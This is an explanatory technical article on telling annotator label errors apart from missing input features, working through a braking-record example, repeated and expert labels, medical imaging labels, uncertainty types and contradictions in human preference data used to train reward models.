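If annotators err more often on hard cases, anchor points lose most of their value, because perfect labels for the stationary lorry case do not show how reliable annotators are at the disputed distance and speed. A wet road and annotator error both remain possible explanations.

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, study label noise that depends on both the input and the class. They prove that, without further assumptions, no learning method can guarantee that its extra error will fall below a floor proportional to the average noise rate, however many records it trains on. This holds even if anchor points exist. They also cite other researchers who used a statistical test and found that label error rates in real data sets do not depend on the class alone.

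If both labels are equally likely to flip at any given input, and that chance is below one half, the more common recorded label is still the right choice, even if the flip rate varies between inputs. An engineer could then conclude that "brake" is the better decision for the disputed records, but still wouldn't know whether the 300 other labels are wrong.

### Labelling the same record twice

A second label for each record can separate the two explanations. Suppose a second annotator watches the same video clips without seeing the first label. If the wet-road explanation is true, both annotators see the road and their labels always agree. If the error explanation is true, they agree only when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

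$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

A small sample is enough. If the error explanation is correct, the chance that ten records all receive matching labels is $0.58^{10}$, or about 0.4%. Occasional mistakes have little effect on the test, since annotators who can see the road and are each wrong 1% of the time still agree on 98% of records.

The second label has to be for the same event. Two different records with the same distance and speed have matching labels 58% of the time under either explanation, because one may come from a wet road and the other from a dry one. This is a problem for methods that use neighbours' labels in place of repeated labels. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) estimates error rates from the agreement between an example's label and those of its two nearest neighbours. Nguyen and colleagues also generate extra labels from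 neighbours. These methods depend on close neighbours having the same true label, which they may not have when a feature is missing. On the braking records, the methods would indicate label errors even if every label were right.

The test can also fail if the second annotator sees less than the first. Annotators who receive only distance and speed might all choose "brake", contradicting 300 correct labels, and their agreement would make the wrong correction look well supported. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023) warns against using a photograph of a skin lesion to correct a label that came from a biopsy or a follow-up consultation. A second pathologist could examine the same biopsy instead, although biopsies don't always settle the diagnosis. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases in which the average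 kappa between observers was only about 0.5.

Agreement among annotators also does not prove that their labels are right. If fog hides the danger in 300 clips, every annotator may label those clips "do not brake". The labels would agree perfectly, as they would under the wet-road explanation, but all 300 would be wrong.

### How many labels each item needs

Most training sets probably contain both label errors and missing features. If annotators mislabel each class with the same probability $e$, two labels per record are enough to measure both problems. The two labels agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, so 82% agreement means an error rate of 10%, provided annotators are right more often than wrong. If 70% of the labels are "brake" at that error rate, the true share of "brake" is 75%.

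Two labels per record are not enough to estimate the true share of braking cases if the two error rates can differ. The same results would appear if 80% of the records called for braking and annotators missed 13% of those but never labelled a record "brake" needlessly. In both cases, 61% of records receive two "brake" labels, 21% receive two "do not brake" labels and 18% receive one of each. Because these percentages must add up to 100, they provide only two independent figures, which cannot determine the true share and both error rates.

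A third label on each record can help distinguish the two cases. All three labels would be "brake" on 54.7% of records in the first case and 53.2% in the second. With 1,000 records, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, roughly as large as the difference itself, so an engineer would need several thousand records to detect it reliably.

Nguyen and colleagues show that, for $C$ classes, the true-label probabilities and error rates are identifiable if and only if each item has at least $2C-1$ labels. Two classes therefore need three labels per item, ten need 19 and a thousand need 1,999. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces an earlier proof that two labels are too few and three are enough. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the earlier result requires each label to be "informative", meaning that no class's pattern of recorded labels can be a blend of the other classes' patterns. This condition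 becomes harder to satisfy as the number of classes grows.

These results rely on labels being independent once the true class is fixed. Labels on the foggy clips violate this assumption because annotators make the same mistakes on the same clips, and adding more annotators who watch those clips would not help.

### Errors and defensible disagreement

When repeated labels differ, the cause may be human label variation rather than error. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two by asking annotators to explain their labels and later judge the explanations.

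Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose, 1,933 explanations in total. At least a month later, each annotator judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them, for a total of 7,732 judgements.

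A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation for it. With each label counted once per sentence pair, 129 of 878 labels (14.7%) were errors. The pairs still had an average of 1.5 accepted labels, which means that much of the disagreement remained.

This definition depends on whether annotators stand by their labels, which isn't quite the same as whether the labels are right. An annotator could stand by a mistake, or reject a label that others find reasonable. In one pair, the first sentence gave a newspaper price that "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second put it at up to $5. One annotator called this a contradiction but later rejected their own explanation, so the label counted as an error even though two of the other three annotators accepted the reasoning.

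Weber-Genzel and colleagues then ranked the 878 labels by how likely they were to be errors, using several methods:

| Method | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.147 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.176 | 21 |
| Variability on a data map | 0.223 | 23 |
| Confidence on a data map | 0.228 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | 0.313 | 46 |
| Votes from 100 crowd workers | 0.325 | 35 |
| Votes from the four annotators | 0.408 | 42 |
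| Approval by the other annotators | 0.465 | 47 |

The comparison puts data maps at a disadvantage because their scores came from a small network trained on only these 500 pairs, without the explanations that GPT-4 could read. Using data-map confidence to break ties between labels with equal votes from the four annotators gave the best result, 0.504. Even with this method, many valid labels would rank above real errors. Most of the false alarms from GPT-4 and from people were valid labels on sentence pairs that had more than one valid label.

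The procedure is also slow, taking about 41 hours per annotator for 500 items. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models to write and judge the explanations instead. The models produced explanations for nearly all three labels on every pair, whereas people had explained 1.76 labels on average. A plausible explanation from a model is therefore weak evidence that a label is right.

Discarding explanations that the models themselves had scored low generally brought the remaining labels closer to the votes of 100 crowd workers, until the cutoff became too strict. Zuo and colleagues report that a newly trained model improved more when they removed the errors found by models than when they removed those found by annotators. They measured improvement by how well the new model predicted the distribution of human labels, so it may reflect a closer match to popular opinion rather than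 fewer mistakes.

### Variation between items, annotators and occasions

Repeated labels can also show whether disagreement comes mainly from the items or from the people who label them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models an annotator's tendency to give the correct label as a sum of effects from the item, the annotator and the occasion. An annotator without medical training might repeatedly reject a true claim about vitamin D, which is an annotator effect. If someone correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but later rejects it when tired, that is an occasion effect. The framework can also include an effect for how each annotator interprets each item, so that two people can have different correct answers for the same item.

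Chew and colleagues applied the model to the VariErr data. When they defined an error as a label that differed from the consensus, the variance was 0.55 between items, 0.09 between annotators and 0.05 between occasions. When they defined it as a label that the same annotator later rejected, the variance was 1.41 between annotators and almost zero between items. Whether errors seem to come from the items or the annotators therefore depends largely on how an error is defined.

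They then modelled which explanations annotators accepted. The variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, 0.23 between particular pairings of author and judge, and 0.02 between authors. Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual truths better than a single shared one. That seems too strong, because by their own criterion, variation between authors and between pairings should be much larger than variation between items, but it is much smaller. The high variance between judges mainly shows that some of the four were stricter than others.

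They acknowledge that two annotators may agree consistently because both use the same shortcut or learned from the same guidelines. They warn that the effects are hard to separate with few annotators or few repeated labels.

For safety-critical data, it makes sense to have several annotators label a sample of records twice, some weeks apart, using all the information the original annotators saw. The results suggest where to look first, but a suspected missing feature still needs to be tested separately.

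| Pattern of repeated labels | Likely cause | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on each record, but records with the same recorded inputs have different labels | A missing feature, or processing that removed it | All annotators misread the same records |
| One annotator changes their answer and the others do not | A slip | The annotator learned something between the two sessions |
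| One annotator repeatedly differs from the rest on many records | Lack of training, or a personal habit | That annotator has expertise the others lack |
| Annotators differ, but each repeats and defends their own answer | Human label variation, or unclear instructions | Some annotators are consistently wrong |
| Most annotators change their answers on the same record | The material they saw doesn't settle the label | Tiredness or haste in one session |
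| Annotators agree with each other but not with a later outcome or laboratory test | They lacked the deciding fact, or share a mistaken rule | The outcome turned on chance, or the test was wrong |

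## When should new input features be added instead of relabelling?

When annotators agree on each braking clip but records with the same distance and speed still have different labels, the dataset probably needs another input feature rather than new labels. Adding one means measuring it for the old records and fitting every car with a sensor for it, so it makes sense to test first whether a missing feature explains the contradictions.

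### Why an added feature cannot raise the Bayes error

Let $X$ be the recorded inputs and $Z$ a new feature. The posterior of a label given $X$ alone is an average of its posteriors given both $X$ and $Z$. The average of the highest posteriors is never below the highest average posterior, so for any input $x$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k P(Y=k \mid X,Z)\,\middle|\,X=x\right] \ge \max_k P(Y=k \mid X=x)$$

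Subtracting both sides from 1 and averaging over all inputs gives $R^*(X,Z) \le R^*(X)$. This makes sense because any classifier that uses only $X$ is also a valid classifier on $(X,Z)$.

The Bayes error falls only if $Z$ changes the best guess for some inputs. If wet roads had 445 "brake" labels in 500 records and dry roads had 255 in 500, "brake" would be the best guess on both surfaces and accuracy would stay at 70%. The feature would still be informative. *Label entropy*, $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, measures uncertainty about a label in bits, from 0 when the label is certain to 1 when two labels are equally likely. Here, average label entropy would fall from 0.88 to 0.75 bits. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) proves that average label entropy can't rise when a new source of data is added, and that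 it stays the same only if the source holds no further information about the label.

Both results describe ideal classifiers and overall averages. A classifier trained on a limited number of examples can get worse when it receives another feature, and even an ideal one can make more errors on one class while making fewer in total.

### The braking records with road surface added

Suppose an engineer goes back to the video and records the road surface for all 1,000 braking records:

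| Road surface | Labelled "brake" | Labelled "do not brake" | Labels that differ from the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 645 | 5 | 5 |
| Dry | 55 | 295 | 55 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 60 |

A classifier that brakes on wet roads and not on dry ones matches $645 + 295 = 940$ labels, so accuracy rises from 70% to 94%. The entropy is 0.065 bits on wet roads and 0.627 on dry ones, which gives an average of

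$$0.65 \times 0.065 + 0.35 \times 0.627 \approx 0.26 \text{ bits}$$

compared with 0.88 before.

Adding the feature also changes which labels look suspicious. A label-error detector that uses only distance and speed could flag all 300 "do not brake" labels. With the feature added, 295 of them match most other dry-road records, and only five still look suspicious. The other 55 records to review are "brake" labels on dry roads, which looked normal before because they agreed with the overall majority. Relabelling the 300 would probably have made 295 correct labels wrong and left these 55 unexamined.

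The 55 labels may be correct too. Brake lights on the car ahead or a child near the kerb could justify braking on a dry road, so someone should watch those clips before changing anything.

Until someone has done so, the new rule is more dangerous than always braking, even though it is more accurate. Always braking matched all 700 "brake" labels, while the new rule misses 55 of them. If a missed stop is 100 times as harmful as a needless one, as before, and the labels are correct, always braking causes 300 units of harm and the new rule causes $55 \times 100 + 5 = 5{,}505$. The car should therefore keep braking on dry roads, where 16% of the labels are "brake", far above the threshold of 1/101. That would change only if reviewers found that at least 52 of the 55 labels were mistakes, or if another feature separated the dangerous dry-road cases from the rest.

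### Tracking the share of ambiguous examples

When the missing feature is less obvious than road surface, an engineer can add candidates one at a time and check whether the model's predictions become more certain. Seedat and colleagues did this with Data-IQ, a method that classes an example as ambiguous when the model's predictions of its label stay uncertain during training. They used records of 9,105 seriously ill hospital patients to predict who would die. They ranked the features by their correlation with death, then added them one at a time from weakest to strongest, retraining the model after each addition.

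As features were added, the share of ambiguous patients fell and the share of easy ones rose, with the largest changes when the most informative features were added. In two of the paper's examples, adding patients instead of features increased the ambiguous share. The paper attributes this to a greater chance that two patients have similar features but different outcomes.

This experiment shows that the measure responds to useful features, but the researchers already had every feature and knew which ones were useful. An engineer would first have to measure each candidate feature on a sample of records.

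The cutoff also needs care, because Data-IQ's published definition compares each example with the median uncertainty of the training set. With a perfect model of the braking records, every record has an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.21 before the engineer adds road surface. Afterwards, the uncertainty is about 0.008 for wet records and 0.13 for dry ones. The median is then about 0.008, and no record is below it, so all 1,000 would still count as ambiguous. With a fixed cutoff of 0.1, the ambiguous share would fall from 100% to 35%. Seedat and colleagues report that some data sets are up to 70% easy, which is impossible under a strict median rule, so they probably used a different cutoff. Anyone repeating the experiment should choose a cutoff before adding features and keep it.

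### Swapping expert judgements

An expert's judgements can contain information that the recorded inputs lack, even if the expert is often wrong. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, present a test for this called ExpertTest. It needs the recorded inputs, the expert's judgement and the later outcome for each case. If the expert knows nothing useful beyond the recorded inputs, it shouldn't matter which of two identical-looking cases received which judgement. The test has five steps:

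1. Choose $L$ separate pairs of cases whose recorded inputs are as similar as possible.
2. Measure the expert's total error on these cases.
3. For each pair, toss a coin and swap the two judgements if it lands heads. Then measure the total error again.
4. Repeat step 3 $K$ times, starting from the original judgements each time.
5. Calculate $\tau$, the share of these $K$ versions with a lower error than the original. Decide ties by another coin toss.

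A small $\tau$ means the original judgements fit the outcomes better than swapped ones do, so the expert probably used information outside the record.

Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the stomach or intestines. The recorded inputs were the nine facts used to calculate the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, and the judgement was the physician's decision whether to admit the patient. The outcome was whether the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or returned to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

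In 477 of the 500 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the two decisions made no difference, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. Of the other 23 swaps, 21 would have increased the number of errors and two would have reduced it, which gave a $\tau$ below 0.001. With 100 pairs, the counts were five and one and $\tau$ was 0.061, so the test can need hundreds of matched pairs even when the expert has extra information.

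Comparing accuracy would have hidden this, because the physicians' decisions matched the outcome for 55% of patients, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was right for 79%. The physicians admitted many patients unnecessarily, but they also admitted 99% of those who had a bad outcome, compared with 73% for the rule. A physician might learn relevant facts by talking to a patient. For example, Alur and colleagues mention the use of blood-thinning medicine, which makes severe bleeding more likely. The score ignores it, and the patient's electronic record may not include it.

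For the braking records, the annotator's label would be the judgement, and the outcome could come from simulating each event without braking. If road surface affects both, swapping labels between records with the same distance and speed will usually increase the number of labels that disagree with the outcomes. The test can therefore distinguish a missing feature from random labelling mistakes, provided the simulation includes the road surface and doesn't rely on the labels. It can't do so if the car needed to brake every time, because all the outcomes are then the same and no swap changes the total.

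The guarantee weakens quickly when the paired inputs differ. If the expert has no extra information, the probability of a false alarm at level $\alpha$ is at most

$$\alpha + \left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^L\right] + \frac{1}{K+1}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the worst-matched pair is from being interchangeable. It is zero for identical inputs. With 500 pairs, even an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 adds 39 percentage points to the bound, so the test is poorly suited to images, which are almost never identical.

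Alur and colleagues also warn that a judgement can affect the outcome. Hospital patients have more opportunity to receive an urgent procedure than patients at home, which could make the physicians look better informed than they were. A separate specialist usually decided on the procedure, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

### Comparing the errors of two models

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, look for missing features without matching cases. They audit risk scores whose formulas are secret by training one model to reproduce the score and another to predict the actual outcome, both from the same recorded features. If the score used a feature missing from the records that also helps predict the outcome, the two models should tend to make errors on the same people, so a positive correlation between their errors is a warning sign of a missing feature.

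The method would also work on the braking records if annotators' labels replaced the score. A model given only distance and speed would assign "brake" a probability of 0.7 on every road, which is too low for wet roads and too high for dry ones. A model of the simulated outcomes would be wrong in the same directions. Random labelling mistakes would not create this pattern.

Tan and colleagues tested four data sets. The errors were correlated for COMPAS, a score for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend (the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13). The correlation was close to zero for the other three, which covered loans, police stops and people at risk of involvement in shootings. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS data through a public records request and may not have received everything that went into the score.

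More data barely reduced the first model's error. On COMPAS's ten-point scale, adding 3,000 people lowered the typical error from 2.0 to 1.98 points, and training on only 1,000 people raised it to 2.1. More flexible models did no better, so the errors are probably not due to a weak model. But a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13 means that the two sets of errors share only 1% to 2% of their variance, so the test does not show that the missing features are important. It also can't identify them, and it would not detect a feature that affected the score but not the outcome.

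### Missing context in medical judgements

Many labels have no later outcome to check against. For these, researchers can compare how often annotators disagree when they have enough information and when they don't. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) makes this comparison with HealthBench, a data set in which physicians judge whether AI answers to medical questions meet written criteria. It uses 8,526 cases from questions in which a separate group process had classified the type of uncertainty.

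| Type of uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Neither | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by 2.55, while true medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. This may be because the physicians were judging an answer rather than making a diagnosis, so they could agree that the answer should admit uncertainty even when nobody knew the right treatment.

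Better questions could still prevent many disagreements, even though the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. That figure measures how well the categories predict disagreement in individual cases, and a cause can predict single cases poorly while still adding many disagreements overall. If the first group had disagreed only 13.2% of the time, there would have been about 500 fewer disagreements out of roughly 1,640, a reduction of about 30%. This estimate is optimistic, because questions with missing context may also be harder in other ways.

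Finding the cases that need more context is difficult. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement between physicians in the full data set of 29,511 cases. Using features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion, they got an AUC of 0.58. Using embeddings of the full text, they got 0.485, which is no better than guessing. Asking physicians what they would have needed to know is probably more useful than training a model to predict where they will disagree.

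### Chest X-rays labelled from written reports

Developers often label chest X-rays by extracting diagnoses from radiologists' reports, because that is cheaper than paying radiologists to examine every image again. But the radiologists who wrote the reports may have known the patient's history or seen earlier X-rays. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen et al., 2021) compared the two kinds of label for 500 X-ray studies. Five radiologists labelled the images without the patient's history, and another labelled the summaries of the reports without seeing the images. The average kappa between the two sets of labels across eight categories was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how the researchers counted uncertain labels.

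One report mentioned "decreased pulmonary edema", or less fluid in the lungs. The label based on the report was positive, but the radiologists who saw only the image labelled it negative. The word "decreased" shows that the report's author was comparing the patient's condition with an earlier examination. A classifier that receives only the new X-ray can't make that comparison, so the previous X-ray is a sensible feature to add.

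Other disagreements need a different remedy. In 223 of the 500 studies, an enlarged central part of the chest was labelled positive from the image but negative from the report. Jain and colleagues think this happened because the person labelling the reports had to leave a general category blank when a more specific one applied. A consistent labelling rule would fix that, but adding an earlier X-ray wouldn't. They also found conditions mentioned in the body of a report but not in its summary, and at least one mistake in a report.

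*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) describes a similar mixture of causes for the 194 of 1,000 studies in which the report label was abnormal but reviewers found nothing abnormal in the image. These included borderline findings, unusual anatomy, poor positioning and obvious errors.

Jain and colleagues changed the labels by training a language model to read a report and predict what radiologists would see in the image. Its labels agreed with the radiologists' image labels better than an existing tool's did (F1 was 0.14 higher on average). Relabelling is a good solution for software that only describes images. For software that diagnoses patients, adding the history or the earlier X-ray would be better, because relabelling removes information that the report's writer had good reason to use.

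The choice of labels also affects which classifier looks best. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, collected expert labels for both the images and the reports of 650 studies from Cambridge University Hospitals. The models ranked differently under the two sets of labels, and for some conditions the best model under one set failed under the other. A team should therefore decide whether a label describes the image or the patient before looking for missing features.

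### More examples or another measurement

With a limited budget, an engineer has to choose between collecting more examples and measuring something new about each one. Hoarau and colleagues propose a rule for choosing case by case. Their system first produces a conformal prediction set, a list of labels designed to include the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. If the list has only one label, the system returns it. Otherwise it compares its estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. If the epistemic estimate is at least as high, it requests labels for more training examples similar to this case. If the aleatoric estimate is higher, it requests the next source of data for the case, such as a blood test. If it runs out of sources and the list still has several labels, it makes no prediction.

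In a test on insects, a better source of data helped far more than extra examples. A classifier that used photographs and locations was 59.0% accurate after training on 20,000 insects, while one that used DNA was 84.5% accurate after training on 1,000.

Their hospital data show that a new source of features can improve detection of one class and worsen detection of another. With basic facts such as age, weight and blood pressure, the classifier found none of the *E. coli* infections. Adding laboratory tests raised the share it found to 2%, and adding bacterial cultures raised it to 40%. But the share of patients with high blood fats that it identified fell from 77% to 66% when laboratory tests were added, and was 67% once cultures were added too. A safety team should therefore check the errors for each class before accepting a new feature.

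The system's one-label answers are also less reliable than the 95% target suggests, because the target is an average over all cases. In the insect test with photographs and locations, the system gave a one-label answer for 327 of 4,000 insects, and 89.9% of those answers were right.

### What "reducible" means

The rule above relies on the common view that more examples reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin tosses. In a second region, a hidden fact determines every label. The standard measure classes all the uncertainty about a label in the second region as epistemic, because anyone who knew the hidden fact could predict the label perfectly. But no amount of data from the first region reduces this uncertainty, while a single example from the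 second removes it.

A fleet of cars that records only in summer has the same problem with icy roads. A million more summer journeys may leave the uncertainty about them unchanged, while a few winter journeys could reduce it a lot. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can reduce and a part that requires data of a different kind.

As Young acknowledges, the conflict disappears if "more data" can mean data from anywhere, but then calling uncertainty reducible no longer helps an engineer decide what to collect. The counterexample is also an extreme case. If one journey in 10,000 is on ice, ordinary collection will eventually help, but the engineer will need about 10,000 records for each icy one.

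Calling aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible" has the same weakness, because a new feature can reduce it. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a house will sell within a month from its price and size. Many houses with the same price and size have different outcomes, and adding location explains much of the difference.

For the braking system, it is clearer to name the remedy for each kind of uncertainty:

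| What is uncertain | What reduces it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How common each label is for a given input | More records of the same kind | A more precise estimate of the 70% |
| What to do in conditions the data do not cover | Records from those conditions | Driving on ice |
| Which label is right when the recorded inputs are the same | A feature that helps decide it | Road surface |
| Whether a particular label is a mistake | Another look at the same event | The 60 records left for review |

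Software can mistake the first three for one another. Many systems estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. Young trained groups of eight networks on a noisy version of the counterexample. The true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368, but the estimate fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 as training continued, because all the networks learned the same cautious answer. With such an estimate, following Hoarau and colleagues' proposed rule would mean adding a new measurement when the system needed examples from another region.

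### When a new feature does not help

Each new feature divides the records into smaller groups, which makes rare dangers harder to rule out. An engineer needs about 300 records of a situation, none labelled "brake", to be 95% confident that the probability of "brake" in that situation is below 1/101, since $(100/101)^{300} \approx 0.05$. Ten yes-or-no features create 1,024 situations, which would require more than 300,000 records. A model can need far fewer if it learns from similar situations, but then its safety depends on how similar those situations are.

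The system must also have the feature when it makes its decision. An annotator can watch a whole clip and see that the car ahead stopped three seconds later, but the braking system can't. Similarly, there is no earlier X-ray at a patient's first visit. An available feature may also be less accurate in use than in the training data. If a sensor in the car misreads the road surface 10% of the time, accuracy on the braking records falls from 94% to about 85%.

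Some features predict the labels only because they identify the annotator. If one annotator had supplied all 700 "brake" labels and another all 300 "do not brake" labels, adding the annotator's name would raise accuracy to 100%, but the name would be useless in a car. A batch number, upload time or camera model can have the same effect if each annotator worked on different batches. An engineer can check for this by testing whether the feature still predicts the labels within each annotator's own records. The gain from such features is sometimes small. In HealthBench, the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in the judgements. Information about the annotator can be a legitimate input when the system is meant to serve that person, as with some reward models.

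### An order of checks

The cheapest checks should come first, because they can make a new sensor unnecessary:

1. Decide what the label means, and fix any rule that allows two answers for the same case.
2. Compare the classifier's inputs with the raw logs, and restore any information that processing removed.
3. Ask other annotators to label a sample of the same events using everything the original annotators saw. Correct the slips they find.
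4. If they agree on each event but the recorded inputs still conflict, ask them what decided the label. Discard any answer that the system could not know in time.
5. Measure the remaining candidates on a few hundred conflicting records. Check the errors for each class on records kept out of training, and repeat the test with the new column shuffled. A useful feature should do much better than its shuffled copy.
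6. Check that the feature also works within each annotator's records and with the accuracy of the real sensor.
7. Add the feature to the whole training set, retrain the model and review the labels that still conflict.

A team that skips the third step may buy a sensor to explain typing mistakes.

If no feature helps, the conflicting labels should stay in the training set. With the usual loss, a model that gives "brake" a probability of $p$ on the original 1,000 records has a total loss of

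$$-700\log p - 300\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. Replacing all the labels with a single *probabilistic label* of 70% "brake" gives the same result, so either method preserves the information needed for a decision. Relabelling the minority would push $p$ towards 1. Borgohain and Mariathas also recommend keeping the full distribution of physicians' judgements, though 94.1% of HealthBench cases have only two physicians. Two votes can only give 0%, 50% or 100%, which is a very rough estimate of a probability.

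The system can also abstain and pass the case to a person. If a needless stop has a loss of 1 and a missed stop has a loss of 100, the expected loss is $1-p$ for braking and $100p$ for not braking. Abstaining is worthwhile only if its expected loss is lower than both. On the dry roads in the example, where $p$ is 0.16, the expected loss is 0.84 for braking and 16 for not braking, so a handover must have an expected loss below 0.84. A hospital can often meet this condition by sending an unclear scan to a radiologist. A car approaching a stationary lorry usually has no time to hand over control, so it should brake.

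## How are contradictions found in human preference labels?

A preference label compares two responses to the same prompt, whereas a braking label describes one record. Developers usually convert these comparisons into one score per response to train a language model. The conversion assumes that the choices fit a single ranking, but some sets of choices don't, even when no two labels conflict directly.

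### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual conversion is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 0.85 gives 70%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing.

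A reward model learns the scores by minimising $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ over all pairs, where $w$ is the response the annotator chose and $l$ is the other one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also describes *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common shortcut that uses the same loss without a separate reward model. A response's score then depends on how much DPO training has raised its probability under the language model.

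### Choices that no scores can match

A *reversed repeat* occurs when the same pair of responses appears with opposite labels. This is the preference version of the braking conflict. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B, the best score difference between them is $\ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$. That difference gives A a 70% probability of being preferred, but it can't match every label.

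Near-identical pairs can also have opposite labels, for example when annotators prefer the short answer to one question and the long answer to a rewording of it. A reward model can match both labels only by giving very different scores to almost the same text, which usually requires memorising the wording.

The third kind is a *preference cycle*, in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Matching all three choices would require $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$, which is impossible. A cycle can arise even when every annotator is consistent:

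| Annotator | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Second | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Third | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A | B | C |

Each majority is two to one, so the odds of the winning response are 2 and their logarithm is 0.69. In the Bradley–Terry model, these logarithms are score differences, and they must cancel around a loop:

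$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

Suppose three annotators rank three responses as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Most of them prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no single ranking matches more than five of their nine pairwise choices. A model that gives each response one score does best by scoring all three equally and predicting 50% for every comparison. Averaged over annotators, its log losses on the three pairs then add up to 2.08. Relabelling would not help because nobody made a mistake, but a separate set of scores for each annotator would match all nine choices.

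An engineer can find cycles by drawing an arrow from each preferred response to the rejected one and searching for closed loops. This requires at least three responses per prompt, compared in pairs, but many data sets have only two. Cycles also disappear when ratings are averaged, because averages always form an order. In the example, every response has an average rank of 2, so the cycle would look like a three-way tie.

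### Ensembles of reward models

HH-RLHF, a data set from the AI company Anthropic, contains 160,800 training pairs of responses. Annotators chose the more helpful or more harmless response in each pair. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Wang and colleagues used an ensemble of trained reward models in 2024 to flag noisy HH-RLHF pairs and flip their labels.

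Suppose an ensemble of three reward models scores the chosen response 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 points below the rejected one. Their agreement makes the label suspect. If the chosen response instead scored 1.5 points lower, 2.0 higher and 0.4 lower, the models would disagree, and the pair might just be hard to judge. Like Brodley and Friedl's filters, the models can also all reject a correct but unusual label.

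### The in-context Shapley audit

Song and colleagues look for suspect labels before any training. They start from Shapley values, which average a record's effect over every subset of the data. Because the number of retrainings this would require doubles with every added record, they replace training with prompting. They show a language model one labelled record as an example and measure how its prediction for a similar record changes.

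On HH-RLHF, the audit works as follows:

1. Find the 15 conversations most similar to a record by comparing embeddings.
2. Show the language model Qwen3.5-9B the record's conversation and two responses in random order, and measure the probability it gives to the annotator's choice.
3. Add one neighbour and its label to the prompt, and measure the probability again.
4. Do the same with each of the other neighbours and average the changes.
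5. Compare this average with the averages of the neighbours themselves, in standard deviations.
6. Flag the 8,500 records whose results are farthest from the median in either direction.
7. Pair each flagged record with the neighbour that lowered its probability most.
8. Ask an arbitrating model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether either label in the pair is objectively wrong, and which one. Its instructions exclude toss-ups.

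If $x_i$ is the record, $y_i$ its label, and $(x_j, y_j)$ the neighbour, the change in step 3 is

$$\Delta_{ij} = \log P(y_i \mid x_j, y_j, x_i) - \log P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A neighbour that lowers the probability of the annotator's choice from 0.6 to 0.3 has a $\Delta$ of about −0.69.

Using one neighbour at a time is a shortcut, because a true Shapley value would also cover groups of neighbours. On 200 test records, the shortcut's rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 with those from a fuller estimate that took 19 times as much computing. Two halves of the fuller estimate correlated with each other at only 0.73, so the shortcut loses little.

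Step 6 uses both extremes because they reveal different problems. At the low end, a label looks ordinary until the model has examples of how annotators labelled similar conversations. At the high end, the model initially assigns the label a very low probability, and the examples only partly raise it.

In one flagged record from the test data, a user who had been drinking asked about driving home. The annotator preferred a response suggesting a test drive to one recommending a bus or taxi. The audit paired this record with a request for help cheating to escape a drink-driving charge, where the annotator had preferred a refusal. Gemini marked the first label as wrong. That seems right, but the two requests are quite different, so the labels hardly contradict each other in the sense used here. Gemini could probably have marked the label as wrong from the first record alone.

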